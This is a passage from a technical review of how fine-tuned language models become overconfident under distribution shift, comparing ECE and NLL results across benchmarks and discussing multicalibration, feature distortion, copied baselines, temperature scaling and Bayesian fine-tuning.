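In the 7-to-1 mix, the model is slightly underconfident on many questions and badly overconfident on a few, and the two errors cancel. In the 1-to-3 mix, the types of question and the model's accuracy on each type are the same as before, but the errors no longer cancel. If all the questions have two options, the NLL rises from 0.33 to 0.87, which is worse than the 0.69 of a uniform guess.

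Calibration is therefore an average over a particular population of questions, so an ECE measured on one mix need not hold for another.

The confidences are 90% in every mix, so they don't reveal the change. Adjusting them on the old questions doesn't help, since the model is already calibrated there. Calibrating on old data can even leave a model worse calibrated on new data than no adjustment would, as an example in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) shows. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) also note in *Calibrated Adaptation* that temperature scaling becomes less effective under shift.

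### What would protect calibration

A model that gave the correct probability for every question would stay calibrated under any covariate shift. In the example, it would give 95% confidence on type A and 55% on type B, and its ECE would be zero in any mix of the two. It could still become miscalibrated if p(y | x) changed. A model with the exact winter probabilities for flu would still give 75% to "yes" in summer, when the correct probability is 25%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) also notes that even the best possible classifier for the old data needs a correction after label shift.

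Multicalibration is a weaker and more attainable requirement. It asks for calibration within many subgroups as well as overall. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, credit the idea to a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and define it through a class of weighting functions h. For confidence c, with r equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the condition is

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x,c)\,(c-r)\bigr]\bigr| < \alpha \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the class}$$

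The tolerance α is a small number. A function h can pick out a subgroup, a confidence range or a combination of the two. If h is 1 for type B and 0 for type A, the left side in the 7-to-1 mix is 1/8 of 35 points, or about 4.4 points. This check detects the fault even though the ECE is zero.

The link to covariate shift comes from reweighting. Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how much more common a question is in the new data than in the old. The overconfidence on the new data is then a weighted average over the old data:

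$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[c-r] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[w(x)\,(c-r)\bigr]$$

When the mix changes from 7-to-1 to 1-to-3, type A becomes 2/7 as common and type B six times as common. The right side is then 7/8 × 2/7 × (−5) + 1/8 × 6 × 35 = 25 points, as in the table. If the class of functions contains w, multicalibration on the old data keeps this quantity below α on the new data. Ye and Li prove a more general bound, which grows with the distance between w and the nearest suitable function in the class. Keeping the model calibrated at every confidence level, not only on average, requires functions that combine the density ratio with ranges of confidence.

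The protection is weak for rare subgroups. If a new test consists entirely of one subgroup, the bound is the tolerance α divided by that subgroup's share of the old data. If α is 1 point, a subgroup that made up an eighth of the old data could be off by 8 points. For a subgroup that made up one question in a thousand, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The same holds for a model calibrated on elementary science and tested on college physics, because college physics questions would be at least that rare in the old data, if they appeared at all.

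Multicalibration boosting adjusts an existing model's predictions to bring them closer to meeting the condition. It uses labelled held-out data to find the function h with the largest violation, adjusts the predictions to reduce that violation, and repeats until no violation exceeds the tolerance. In Ye and Li's simulations, more groups and finer ranges of predictions improved calibration but could slightly increase overall prediction error, and too many rounds led to overfitting.

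Ye and Li also cite studies, including one on health surveys, in which multicalibrated predictors matched and often beat methods that reweight the data for a specific new population. Health surveys come with natural subgroups, such as age and sex, but for language models someone has to define the subgroups. Ye and Li mention one attempt from 2024, which grouped inputs by the similarity of their internal representations or by labels from a language model.

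Under concept shift, grouping by questions alone is not enough. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that no single predictor can be best for every new population if the right answers differ between populations. It defines groups by questions and answers together. If these groups cover the shift, adjusting the model's outputs afterwards can barely improve them on any new population, but a different model might still do much better.

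### Why no method can guarantee calibration under an unknown shift

Suppose a model answers a set of questions with mean confidence m. If every answer is wrong, its ECE is m, and if every answer is right, its ECE is 1 − m. At least one of these values is 0.5 or higher, so no method can guarantee an ECE below 0.5 for every possible answer key.

Real shifts are rarely that adversarial, and a user can often collect new questions without their answers. But Garg and colleagues prove that even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, nobody can know a model's accuracy on the new data without assumptions that determine p(y | x) there. The same limit applies to overconfidence, because a user can compute mean confidence from the new questions but not accuracy.

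Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, but the flu example works too. Assume that the model looks only for a fever and is perfectly calibrated in winter. It answers "yes" with 75% confidence if the note mentions a fever and "no" with 87.5% confidence if it doesn't. A new batch of 1,000 notes arrives, and 360 of them mention a fever, compared with 600 per 1,000 in winter. Two explanations fit these notes equally well:

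| | Covariate shift: fever is rarer but still means a 75% chance of flu | Label shift: only 10% of patients have flu |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among 360 notes with fever | 270 | 90 |
| Right answers among 640 notes without fever | 560 | 630 |
| Mean confidence | 83% | 83% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 72% |
| ECE | 0 points | 25 points |

If we know which explanation is right, we can correct the probabilities. Under label shift, we can use the share of notes that mention a fever to work out that 10% of the patients have flu, and then apply Bayes' rule to get the correct probabilities. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses similar reasoning to estimate calibration error without labels for the new data. For covariate shift, *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that recalibration works if the density ratio is known or can be estimated well,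 and argues that it is probably impossible otherwise. But a correction for one kind of shift gives wrong results under the other.

Methods that predict accuracy from confidence also rely on an assumption, even if it is unstated. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold so that the share of old answers above it equals the accuracy on the old data. The predicted accuracy on the new data is then the share of new answers above the same threshold. On a range of image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it must fail in the example with types A and B, because any method that uses only the confidences gives the same estimate for every mix. Checking the answers to 100 of the new questions would measure accuracy with a standard error of about 5 points, which is enough to distinguish 65% from 90%.

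### Why confidence need not fall on unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training does not require a model to be less confident on unfamiliar questions, because the loss covers only the training questions. The model's confidence on other questions depends on how the network extrapolates.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a common type of network extrapolates badly. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number s. Eventually sx stays in one region, where the difference between the logits of options i and j is

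$$z_i - z_j = s\,(v_i-v_j)\cdot x + (a_i-a_j)$$

The vectors v and constants a are fixed for that region. Unless two options have identical vectors, the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing with s for almost every x, and confidence approaches 100%. For example, with two options, zero constants and a logit difference of 0.5 at s = 1, confidence rises from 62% to 99.3% at s = 10. If the logits are divided by a temperature of 2, confidence still approaches 100%, but s must be twice as large to reach the same level.

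This is a result about a limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. They therefore also measured confidence on real images and noise. The following figures are for a network trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, first in the ordinary way and then with extra training to keep confidence low on noise and on images near it:

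| Test images | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Mean confidence, extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other categories) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

Confidence did fall on unfamiliar images, but stayed far above the 10% of a uniform guess. The extra training fixed this for noise and greatly reduced it for house numbers, but did nothing for CIFAR-100, whose pictures look more like the training images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network, which provably prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. Neither remedy addresses the more ordinary case of a hard exam question that resembles an easy one.

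*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that a network's confidence is a fairly good sign of whether an image comes from the training distribution. In random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the familiar image gets higher confidence 75% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset and network, compared with 50% by chance. One reason is that unfamiliar images often lack the features that the network detects, so its final activations are smaller and its logits closer together. The paper finds that confidence fails as a warning more often because the network's last layer represents the new image much like a training image than because the network is extrapolating.

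### What changes in a transformer

The theorem by Hein and colleagues does not carry over directly to modern language models, which are transformers. These models use attention and smooth activation functions, so their logits are not piecewise linear. They also normalize their activations. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a vector of activations and divides by the standard deviation, while Llama models use a variant that only divides by the root mean square. With either method, multiplying the vector by ten has almost no effect on the result.

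In Llama-2-7B, the last normalization produces a vector of 4,096 numbers with a length of 64, which is then multiplied by learned scaling factors. If the output weights of two options, with those factors included, differ by a vector of length d, their logits can differ by at most 64d. This limit holds for any input, but it is too loose to prevent high confidence. With d = 1, the logits could differ by up to 64, and a difference of 7 is enough for 99.9% confidence in one of two options.

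Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a related result that takes training into account. For infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared loss, a single layer normalization keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. In experiments on simple curves, small networks without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data indefinitely, while the outputs of those with it levelled off. The result depends on how training proceeds, because Ziomek and colleagues also show that some weights fit the data equally well and still produce unbounded outputs. Even a bounded logit can be large enough to give very high confidence.

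A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be multiplied by ten like a numeric input, and there are only finitely many prompts up to a given maximum length. Language models can still be highly confident on meaningless prompts. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) reports that fine-tuned language models often kept their original answers, with high confidence, on text scrambled so badly that people answered almost at random. Calibrating the models did not solve the problem.

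### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Pretraining exposes a language model to varied text, which should help it tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning can damage this ability. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens in a simple linear model. The model computes features from its input, and a final layer, the head, turns them into an output. Fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that occur in the fine-tuning data, but it changes the head for all inputs.

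In an invented example, the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂. The head is a single number that multiplies this feature and starts at zero. The only training input is (1, 0), with a target of 2. Training the head alone, called linear probing, sets it to 2, which is right for every input. If gradient descent with very small steps trains the head and the feature together, the feature becomes 1.60x₁ + x₂ and the head becomes 1.25. The output for (1, 0) is still 2, but the output for (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2, because training fitted the head to a feature whose x₁ coefficient had grown while its x₂ coefficient stayed the same.

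Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten image datasets with distribution shifts. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted data (59% against 66%). Training the head first and then the whole network was more accurate than either method on both kinds of data. These experiments measured accuracy, so they show that distortion can cause errors but not that it causes overconfidence.

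In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same. They then gave it Wikipedia text, for which the task makes no sense. Its mean confidence on this text was higher than on the Quora questions throughout training and reached almost 100% after three passes through the training data. Two-dimensional maps of the model's internal representations suggest why. Texts from different sources formed separate groups before fine-tuning but were much harder to distinguish afterwards. This resembles the overlap that Pearce and colleagues found in image networks. It could also produce the two-type example above, because a model that represents two types of question identically must give them the same confidence.

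If lost features cause overconfidence, methods that preserve them should reduce it. He and colleagues tested several on three tasks, each with a shifted test set:

| Method | ECE on shifted entailment questions | ECE on pairs of tweets | ECE on shifted sentence completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.1 points | 10.1 points | 8.8 points |
| Adapters (small added modules) | 2.0 points | 9.8 points | 11.1 points |
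| LoRA | 1.7 points | 8.6 points | 4.4 points |
| Mixout (randomly restores pretrained weights) | 1.1 points | 5.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Continued pretraining task on general text | 1.2 points | 1.3 points | 5.2 points |

The last method keeps training the model to fill in missing words, with the original model's predictions as targets. It cut the ECE on tweets by almost 9 points without reducing accuracy. Most of the results support the explanation, but freezing the pretrained weights is not enough by itself. LoRA and adapters, which both freeze them, barely helped on tweets, and adapters made sentence completion worse. The methods also limit training in other ways, so the improvements may not come only from the preserved features.

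Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, show that preserving features can worsen calibration. They trained RoBERTa's head before the rest of the model. On RTE, a small set of questions about whether one text follows from another, training the head first made its weights about 40 times as large. Large head weights let the model fit the answers with smaller changes to its features, but they also raise the logits. The expected calibration error (ECE) of full fine-tuning barely changed, from 21.2 to 21.7 points, but that of LoRA rose from 11.9 to 18.1 points. This test used familiar data, so it does not show what happens under distribution shift.

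Feature distortion may be weaker in the multiple-choice experiments with Llama and Qwen. RoBERTa needed a new head for each task, and in the linear theory much of the distortion occurs because the features change while an untrained head is still learning. Llama and Qwen answer with a letter using the output layer from pretraining, which can already produce sensible answers before fine-tuning.

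## How overconfident fine-tuned models are on shifted test sets

After ordinary fine-tuning on elementary science questions, two open language models had an ECE of about 16 points on new questions of the same kind and about 35 points on college and professional exam questions. On the exams, their confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning here means training a single set of weights with AdamW, without a Bayesian method or later adjustment of the probabilities.

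Studies of smaller models had already found the same tendency. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested image classifiers on pictures with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other corruption. Calibration got worse as the corruption increased, and models that were well calibrated on clean pictures were not always well calibrated on corrupted ones. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two early pretrained language models, and tested them on a second dataset for the same task. The models were well calibrated on data like their training data but less so on the second dataset. Desai and Durrett's training sets were far larger than the roughly 5,000 questions in OpenBookQA.

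### Llama-2-7B

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA and tested both the version trained for 5,000 steps and the checkpoint selected for its validation accuracy. They report standard deviations but not the number of runs.

| Test set | Accuracy, 5,000 steps | ECE | NLL | Accuracy, selected checkpoint | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 78.7% | 16.1 | 0.99 | 77.7% | 9.8 | 0.71 |
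| ARC-Easy | 77.7% | 15.8 | 1.04 | 76.7% | 8.6 | 0.69 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9% | 22.2 | 1.30 | 68.0% | 12.2 | 0.95 |
| MMLU computer science | 42.0% | 34.2 | 1.90 | 43.5% | 22.0 | 1.40 |
| MMLU engineering | 41.2% | 38.4 | 2.19 | 44.4% | 20.7 | 1.42 |
| MMLU law | 37.4% | 35.2 | 2.12 | 37.4% | 28.4 | 1.81 |
| MMLU health | 48.3% | 34.2 | 2.09 | 47.7% | 23.2 | 1.48 |

On ARC-Easy, the 5,000-step model is about as accurate and as well calibrated as on OpenBookQA. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy is 11 points lower and its ECE 6 points higher. On all four MMLU subjects, its ECE is more than twice its ECE on OpenBookQA. Its NLLs on these subjects are also far above the 1.386 that a uniform guess would give, although it answers 37% to 48% of the questions correctly.

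The selected checkpoint is about as accurate on MMLU as the other version, averaging 43% over the four subjects compared with 42%, but its average ECE is much lower, at 23.6 points instead of 35.5. Both versions started from the same pretrained model and were tested on the same questions, so the 12-point difference comes from the fine-tuning run. An ECE of 35 points on MMLU therefore reflects a particular training run as much as Llama-2-7B itself. Even so, the selected checkpoint's ECE on every MMLU subject is more than twice its ECE on OpenBookQA.

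### Llama-3.2-3B

Cong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer, smaller model and college-level science subjects. Their figures are averages over five runs. The fourth column is the sum of the accuracy and the ECE, which is the highest mean confidence possible given those two values.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence, at most | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 81.6% | 16.3 | 97.9% | 1.32 |
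| ARC-Easy | 79.4% | 18.0 | 97.4% | 1.56 |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.1% | 26.6 | 96.7% | 2.28 |
| College biology | 55.0% | 32.1 | 87.1% | 2.14 |
| College computer science | 42.8% | 32.9 | 75.7% | 2.07 |
| College chemistry | 40.4% | 32.9 | 73.3% | 2.16 |
| College physics | 37.3% | 38.1 | 75.4% | 2.29 |
| College mathematics | 35.2% | 35.2 | 70.4% | 2.13 |
| Average of the five college subjects | 42.1% | 34.2 | 76.3% | 2.16 |

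The average NLL on the college subjects is much worse than a uniform guess, even though the model's accuracy is 17 points above chance.

The model answers 70.1% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, yet its NLL of 2.28 is almost as bad as on college physics. If it had given every answer 70.1% confidence, its NLL would have been about 0.94.

This is probably because the model makes fewer but far more extreme errors on ARC-Challenge. The average loss on wrong answers is at most the NLL divided by the error rate. For ARC-Challenge this limit is 7.6, and the true value is probably close to it, because right answers given with about 97% confidence add very little to the NLL. A loss of 7.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.05% for the correct option. On the college subjects the model makes about twice as many errors, but the limit is only 3.7, which corresponds to a probability of 2.4%.

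So the two measures rank the shifts differently. By ECE, the college subjects are clearly worse than ARC-Challenge. By NLL they are about equal.

### Confidence falls about half as far as accuracy

If Llama-3.2-3B is overconfident in every bin, its confidence fell about 22 points, from 97.9% on OpenBookQA to 76.3% on the college subjects, while its accuracy fell about 40 points. Its true confidence on the college subjects may be a little lower than 76.3%, because on tests of about 100 questions some bins will look underconfident by chance.

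The same calculation for Llama-2-7B, averaged over its four MMLU subjects, gives a similar picture:

| Model | Confidence, OpenBookQA to MMLU | Fall | Accuracy, OpenBookQA to MMLU | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.9% to 76.3% | 21.6 | 81.6% to 42.1% | 39.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5,000 steps | 94.8% to 77.7% | 17.1 | 78.7% to 42.2% | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected checkpoint | 87.5% to 66.8% | 20.7 | 77.7% to 43.3% | 34.4 |

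These models do become less confident on unfamiliar questions. Llama-3.2-3B's average confidence drops by 22 points to 76%, so someone monitoring it could infer that something had changed. But the model is still overconfident, because well under half of its answers are right.

The table also shows that roughly half of Llama-3.2-3B's overconfidence on MMLU is not due to the shift. The model is overconfident by 34 points on MMLU, and about 16 of these were already present on familiar questions. The other 18 arose because its confidence fell less than its accuracy on MMLU.

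Relative to its error rate, the model is less overconfident on the college subjects, where its ECE is 59% of the error rate, compared with 89% on both OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. Accuracy is 11.5 points lower on ARC-Challenge than on OpenBookQA, but if every bin is overconfident on both tests, confidence is at most about one point lower. The college questions look different enough to lower the model's confidence, but the harder school questions in ARC-Challenge apparently do not.

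### The same test after different fine-tuning

The two ARC sets help to separate the effect of unfamiliar questions from that of harder ones, because both papers also fine-tuned models on ARC itself. The test stays the same and only the fine-tuning data differ:

| Test set and model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-7B | ARC-Challenge | 66.3% | 31.0 | 3.28 |
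| | OpenBookQA | 67.9% | 22.2 | 1.30 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.2-3B | ARC-Challenge | 72.5% | 25.4 | 2.48 |
| | OpenBookQA | 70.1% | 26.6 | 2.28 |
| ARC-Easy, Llama-2-7B | ARC-Easy | 84.7% | 13.4 | 1.26 |
| | OpenBookQA | 77.7% | 15.8 | 1.04 |
| ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B | ARC-Easy | 88.4% | 10.5 | 1.03 |
| | OpenBookQA | 79.4% | 18.0 | 1.56 |

On ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-7B is better calibrated after training on OpenBookQA than after training on ARC-Challenge itself, probably because it made about 18 passes over ARC-Challenge but only four over OpenBookQA. Llama-3.2-3B has nearly the same ECE after training on either dataset.

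On ARC-Easy, the shifted models' ECE is 2.4 and 7.5 points higher. They are also 7 and 9 points less accurate, so most of the ECE increase for Llama-3.2-3B matches its extra errors.

At least for shifts of this size, distribution shift therefore harms calibration only when it adds errors that the model's confidence does not reflect. Too many passes over a small dataset can do as much harm, even on questions similar to the training data. Neither paper includes a model fine-tuned on MMLU, so the same comparison cannot be made for that benchmark.

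### What a larger model changes

In the Qwen3 results described earlier (Samplawski et al.), larger models had lower ECE on OpenBookQA only because they made fewer mistakes.

Knowledge seems to matter more than size for calibration error. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which has about as many parameters as Llama-2-7B but answers more of these questions correctly. After fine-tuning, Mistral-7B gets 82.3% of ARC-Challenge right and has an ECE of 16.1 points, while Llama-2-7B gets 66.3% right and has an ECE of 31.0 points. The ECE is 91% of the error rate for Mistral-7B and 92% for Llama-2-7B. Mistral-7B has about half the calibration error because it makes about half as many errors and is no less confident when it makes them.

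Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned three models on MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The ECE was 5.8 points for RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, 6.1 for Llama-2-7B and 5.7 for Llama-2-13B. The difference between the two Llama models is no larger than the standard deviation between runs, although the researchers describe the larger one as inherently better calibrated. The larger model's ECE is also a slightly higher share of its error rate (59% against 56%).

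All these comparisons use familiar test data. They imply that a larger model's low ECE may not hold on shifted data if the model makes many mistakes there. On OpenBookQA, Qwen3-14B has a small error rate, and its ECE is 85% of that rate. If its error rate were 30% on shifted data and the ratio of ECE to error rate stayed at 85%, its ECE would be about 26 points. If the ratio fell to 59%, as it did for Llama-3.2-3B on the college subjects, the ECE would still be about 18 points.

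A model with more knowledge will get more of a particular shifted test right. College physics, for example, may be hard for a 3-billion-parameter model and easy for a much larger one. But larger models still appear to be highly confident in their remaining errors, which occur on harder questions.

The two Llama models fit this reading. Llama-2-7B has more than twice as many parameters as Llama-3.2-3B, but both get about 42% of their MMLU questions right and have an ECE of about 35 points. This is weak evidence because the models differ in more than size.

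### Other tasks and noisy images

Shihab and colleagues tested ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on three other shifts, with five runs each. They trained for three passes with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0002.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | ECE | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | SNLI, the same task with image captions | 9.8 points | 71.2% |
| Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | 12.1 points | 68.4% |
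| SQuAD, questions about passages | AdversarialQA, deliberately difficult questions about passages | 14.2 points | 65.8% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. All three figures are well above the 50% expected from blind guessing, so the models' uncertainty still helps somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones after the shift. On SNLI, accuracy was 87.8% after discarding the 20% of answers with the highest uncertainty.

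For the model fine-tuned on MNLI, ECE rose from 6.1 points on MNLI to 9.8 on SNLI. Shihab and colleagues report that the extra overconfidence on SNLI is mainly in answers with 70% to 90% confidence. Their main in-distribution results cover MNLI, SST-2 (film reviews) and QQP (question pairs), so the other two shifted scores show how overconfident the models are, but not how much the shift contributed.

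These increases are much smaller than those from OpenBookQA to MMLU. In the first two shifts, the task and the possible answers stay the same and only the texts change. MNLI also has several hundred thousand training pairs, and a model trained on each one three times has less opportunity to become highly confident in memorized answers. The figures agree with the RoBERTa results in the previous section, where full fine-tuning gave ECEs of about 4 to 10 points on shifted data.

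On AdversarialQA, the model gave exactly the expected answer to only 40.8% of the questions, and its ECE was 14.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B had an ECE of 34 points at a similar accuracy, but the two figures are not directly comparable. In AdversarialQA the model has to find a stretch of text in the passage instead of choosing one of four letters, so confidence and correctness may be measured differently.

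Samplawski and colleagues created a more controlled shift with medical images. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which accepts images and text, on SLAKE, then added increasing levels of random noise to the test images. The noise's standard deviation ranged from 1 to 128 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They trained four models and tested each ten times at every noise level because the noise is random.

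This experiment damages the images but keeps the questions and correct answers the same, so the loss of accuracy can only come from the damage. Accuracy fell sharply for every method tested, and NLL rose. Even on the clean images, ordinary fine-tuning had a worse NLL than a uniform guess.

At the highest noise level, they also measured the model's uncertainty on the questions it got wrong, using entropy (the sum of −p ln p over all the options). For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0.69 at 50% confidence, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%. If the model's confidence reflected how little information was left in the input, its entropy would be near 0.69. The ordinarily fine-tuned model still had low entropy on its errors, with or without weight decay. Because this measure includes only wrong answers, a change in accuracy cannot hide or exaggerate the problem as it can with ECE.

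### How much the OpenBookQA results can support

The rise in ECE on MMLU is far too large to be sampling noise, but the differences between subjects could be noise. Cong and colleagues give standard errors of 1.0 to 2.2 points for the ECEs on college subjects. These reflect only the variation between training runs, which were all tested on the same questions. With about 100 questions in a subject, a different set of questions could easily move the accuracy by 5 points, and the ECE with it. The 6-point difference in ECE between physics and biology is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the two subjects. Averaging over five subjects reduces the uncertainty from the choice of questions to about 2 points, so the average ECE of 34.2 is much more reliable than the ECE for any single subject.

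The results in Yang and colleagues' table are also more precise for some subjects than for others. Engineering consists of one MMLU task, while health combines seven and so has at least 700 questions. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs is 2.0 points for engineering and 0.3 for health.

A more basic objection, from Samplawski and colleagues, is that training on OpenBookQA and testing on ARC or MMLU is a poor test of performance under shift. Fine-tuning barely raises accuracy on most of these datasets, so the final accuracy depends mainly on pretraining. Some of the test questions may also have been in the pretraining text, in which case the model would already have seen them even though they were new relative to the fine-tuning set.

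The two versions of Llama-2-7B were trained differently enough to change the ECE by 12, but their average accuracy on MMLU differs by only about one point. This comparison is a weak test of whether fine-tuning teaches something that carries over to new subjects. It is still useful for studying overconfidence, because it shows that fine-tuning can change a model's confidence a great deal while leaving its knowledge almost unchanged.

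However, neither Yang and colleagues' nor Cong and colleagues' tables of shifted results include the model before fine-tuning. Pretrained models can also have poor option probabilities, as the earlier comparison of models before and after fine-tuning showed. Without the starting model's scores on the same MMLU subjects, nobody can tell how much of the 34 or 35 points came from fine-tuning.

Samplawski and colleagues propose a cleaner test with their Circuit Logic dataset. Each randomly generated circuit has two equivalent forms, a diagram drawn in text characters and a logical formula. Researchers can fine-tune a model on either form and test it on the other, changing how the question is presented without changing the reasoning problem. Random circuits are also unlikely to appear in pretraining text, and fine-tuning more than doubles accuracy on diagrams, so the model learns a new skill that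 might not carry over.

### Baselines copied between papers

Some published tables make the effect of the shift look larger than it was in any one model. Lin and colleagues compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on the same test sets as Yang and colleagues. Their ECEs for ordinary fine-tuning match a mixture of the earlier figures:

| Source | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
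|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 5,000 steps | 16.1 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, selected checkpoint | 9.8 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 28.4 | 23.2 |
| Lin and colleagues | 9.8 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |

The OpenBookQA score comes from the selected checkpoint, and the six shifted scores come from the 5,000-step model. The accuracies, NLLs and standard deviations follow the same pattern, so coincidence is implausible. In the combined row, the average ECE rises by 26 points between OpenBookQA and MMLU, but it actually rose by only 19 points in the 5,000-step model and 14 in the selected checkpoint.

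The original paper may have contributed to the confusion. It first says that the shifted tests use the selected checkpoint, then presents the main table of results as coming from the 5,000-step model. That table also has a copying error. In the row for an ensemble of three models, the OpenBookQA scores (68.0% accuracy and an ECE of 24.7 points) are those of the small WinoGrande set. The in-distribution table gives the ensemble's OpenBookQA scores as 79.3% and 13.3 points.

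Copied baselines also differ from the new method in how they were trained. Lin and colleagues attach their adapters to the query and key matrices and the output layer, whereas Yang and colleagues used the query and value matrices and the output layer. Lin and colleagues also train with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by giving a small part of the target probability to the wrong options. A copied baseline has neither this adapter placement nor label smoothing, so the comparison cannot separate their effects from that of the new method.

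Ordinary fine-tuning still leaves models more overconfident on MMLU than on OpenBookQA, since each of Yang and colleagues' two versions shows this separately. But the copied row doesn't independently confirm the finding, and it makes comparisons with the remedies unreliable. In Lin and colleagues' table, the shifted ECEs for full Laplace-LoRA come from the selected checkpoint, while those for ordinary fine-tuning come from the 5,000-step model. On MMLU, the choice of checkpoint alone changes the ECE by about 12 points.

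## What temperature scaling and Bayesian fine-tuning change

Temperature scaling and Bayesian fine-tuning both remove much of a fine-tuned model's overconfidence on college exam questions without changing its accuracy much, but they address different possible causes. Temperature scaling corrects for logits that are too large by one common factor. Bayesian fine-tuning is based on the fact that many sets of weights fit a small training set about equally well, so the confidence of any single set can be misleading. Their results on shifted questions are therefore some evidence about what causes the overconfidence.

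### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in 2017. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual and then leave its weights alone.
2. Compute the logits for held-out questions from the same source as the training data.
3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest NLL on those questions.
4. Divide all later logits by T before applying the softmax.

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

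In the satellite question from the first section, a temperature of 2 lowers the model's confidence in the wrong answer B from 83% to 58% and raises the probability of the right answer C from 11% to 21%. The model still answers B, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order.

A temperature fitted on one set of questions may not suit another. Suppose a model prefers its answer by a margin of 6 on every OpenBookQA question and gets 80% of them right. Its confidence is 99.3%, and a temperature of 2.4 lowers this to 80%. On physics questions, the margin falls to 4 and the accuracy to 40%. The same temperature lowers confidence from 95% to 64%, which reduces the overconfidence from 55 points to 24. Removing the rest would take a temperature of 5.8, which nobody could work out from the OpenBookQA questions.

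### Averaging over plausible weights

Ordinary fine-tuning produces a point estimate, a single set of weights. A Bayesian method instead produces a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, and averages the predictions of N sets drawn from it:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \theta_n)$$

If a question has two options and the gap between their logits averages 4 over the plausible weights, a point estimate with that gap has a confidence of 98%. Averaging the confidence over those weights lowers it to 97% if the gap has a standard deviation of 1, and to 82% if the standard deviation is 4. Dividing the point estimate's logits by about 1.1 and 2.6, respectively, would give the same results.

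Averaging predictions over plausible weights works like a temperature that can differ from question to question. In principle this is a big advantage under distribution shift, because it could lower confidence on unfamiliar questions and leave it unchanged on familiar ones, without labelled examples of the unfamiliar questions. But this requires the predictions from different plausible weights to differ more on unfamiliar questions, which they might not.

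### How the main methods find the weights

**Laplace-LoRA** starts from a model that AdamW has already trained. It measures the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, meaning how sharply the loss rises when they change, and fits a normal distribution with covariance

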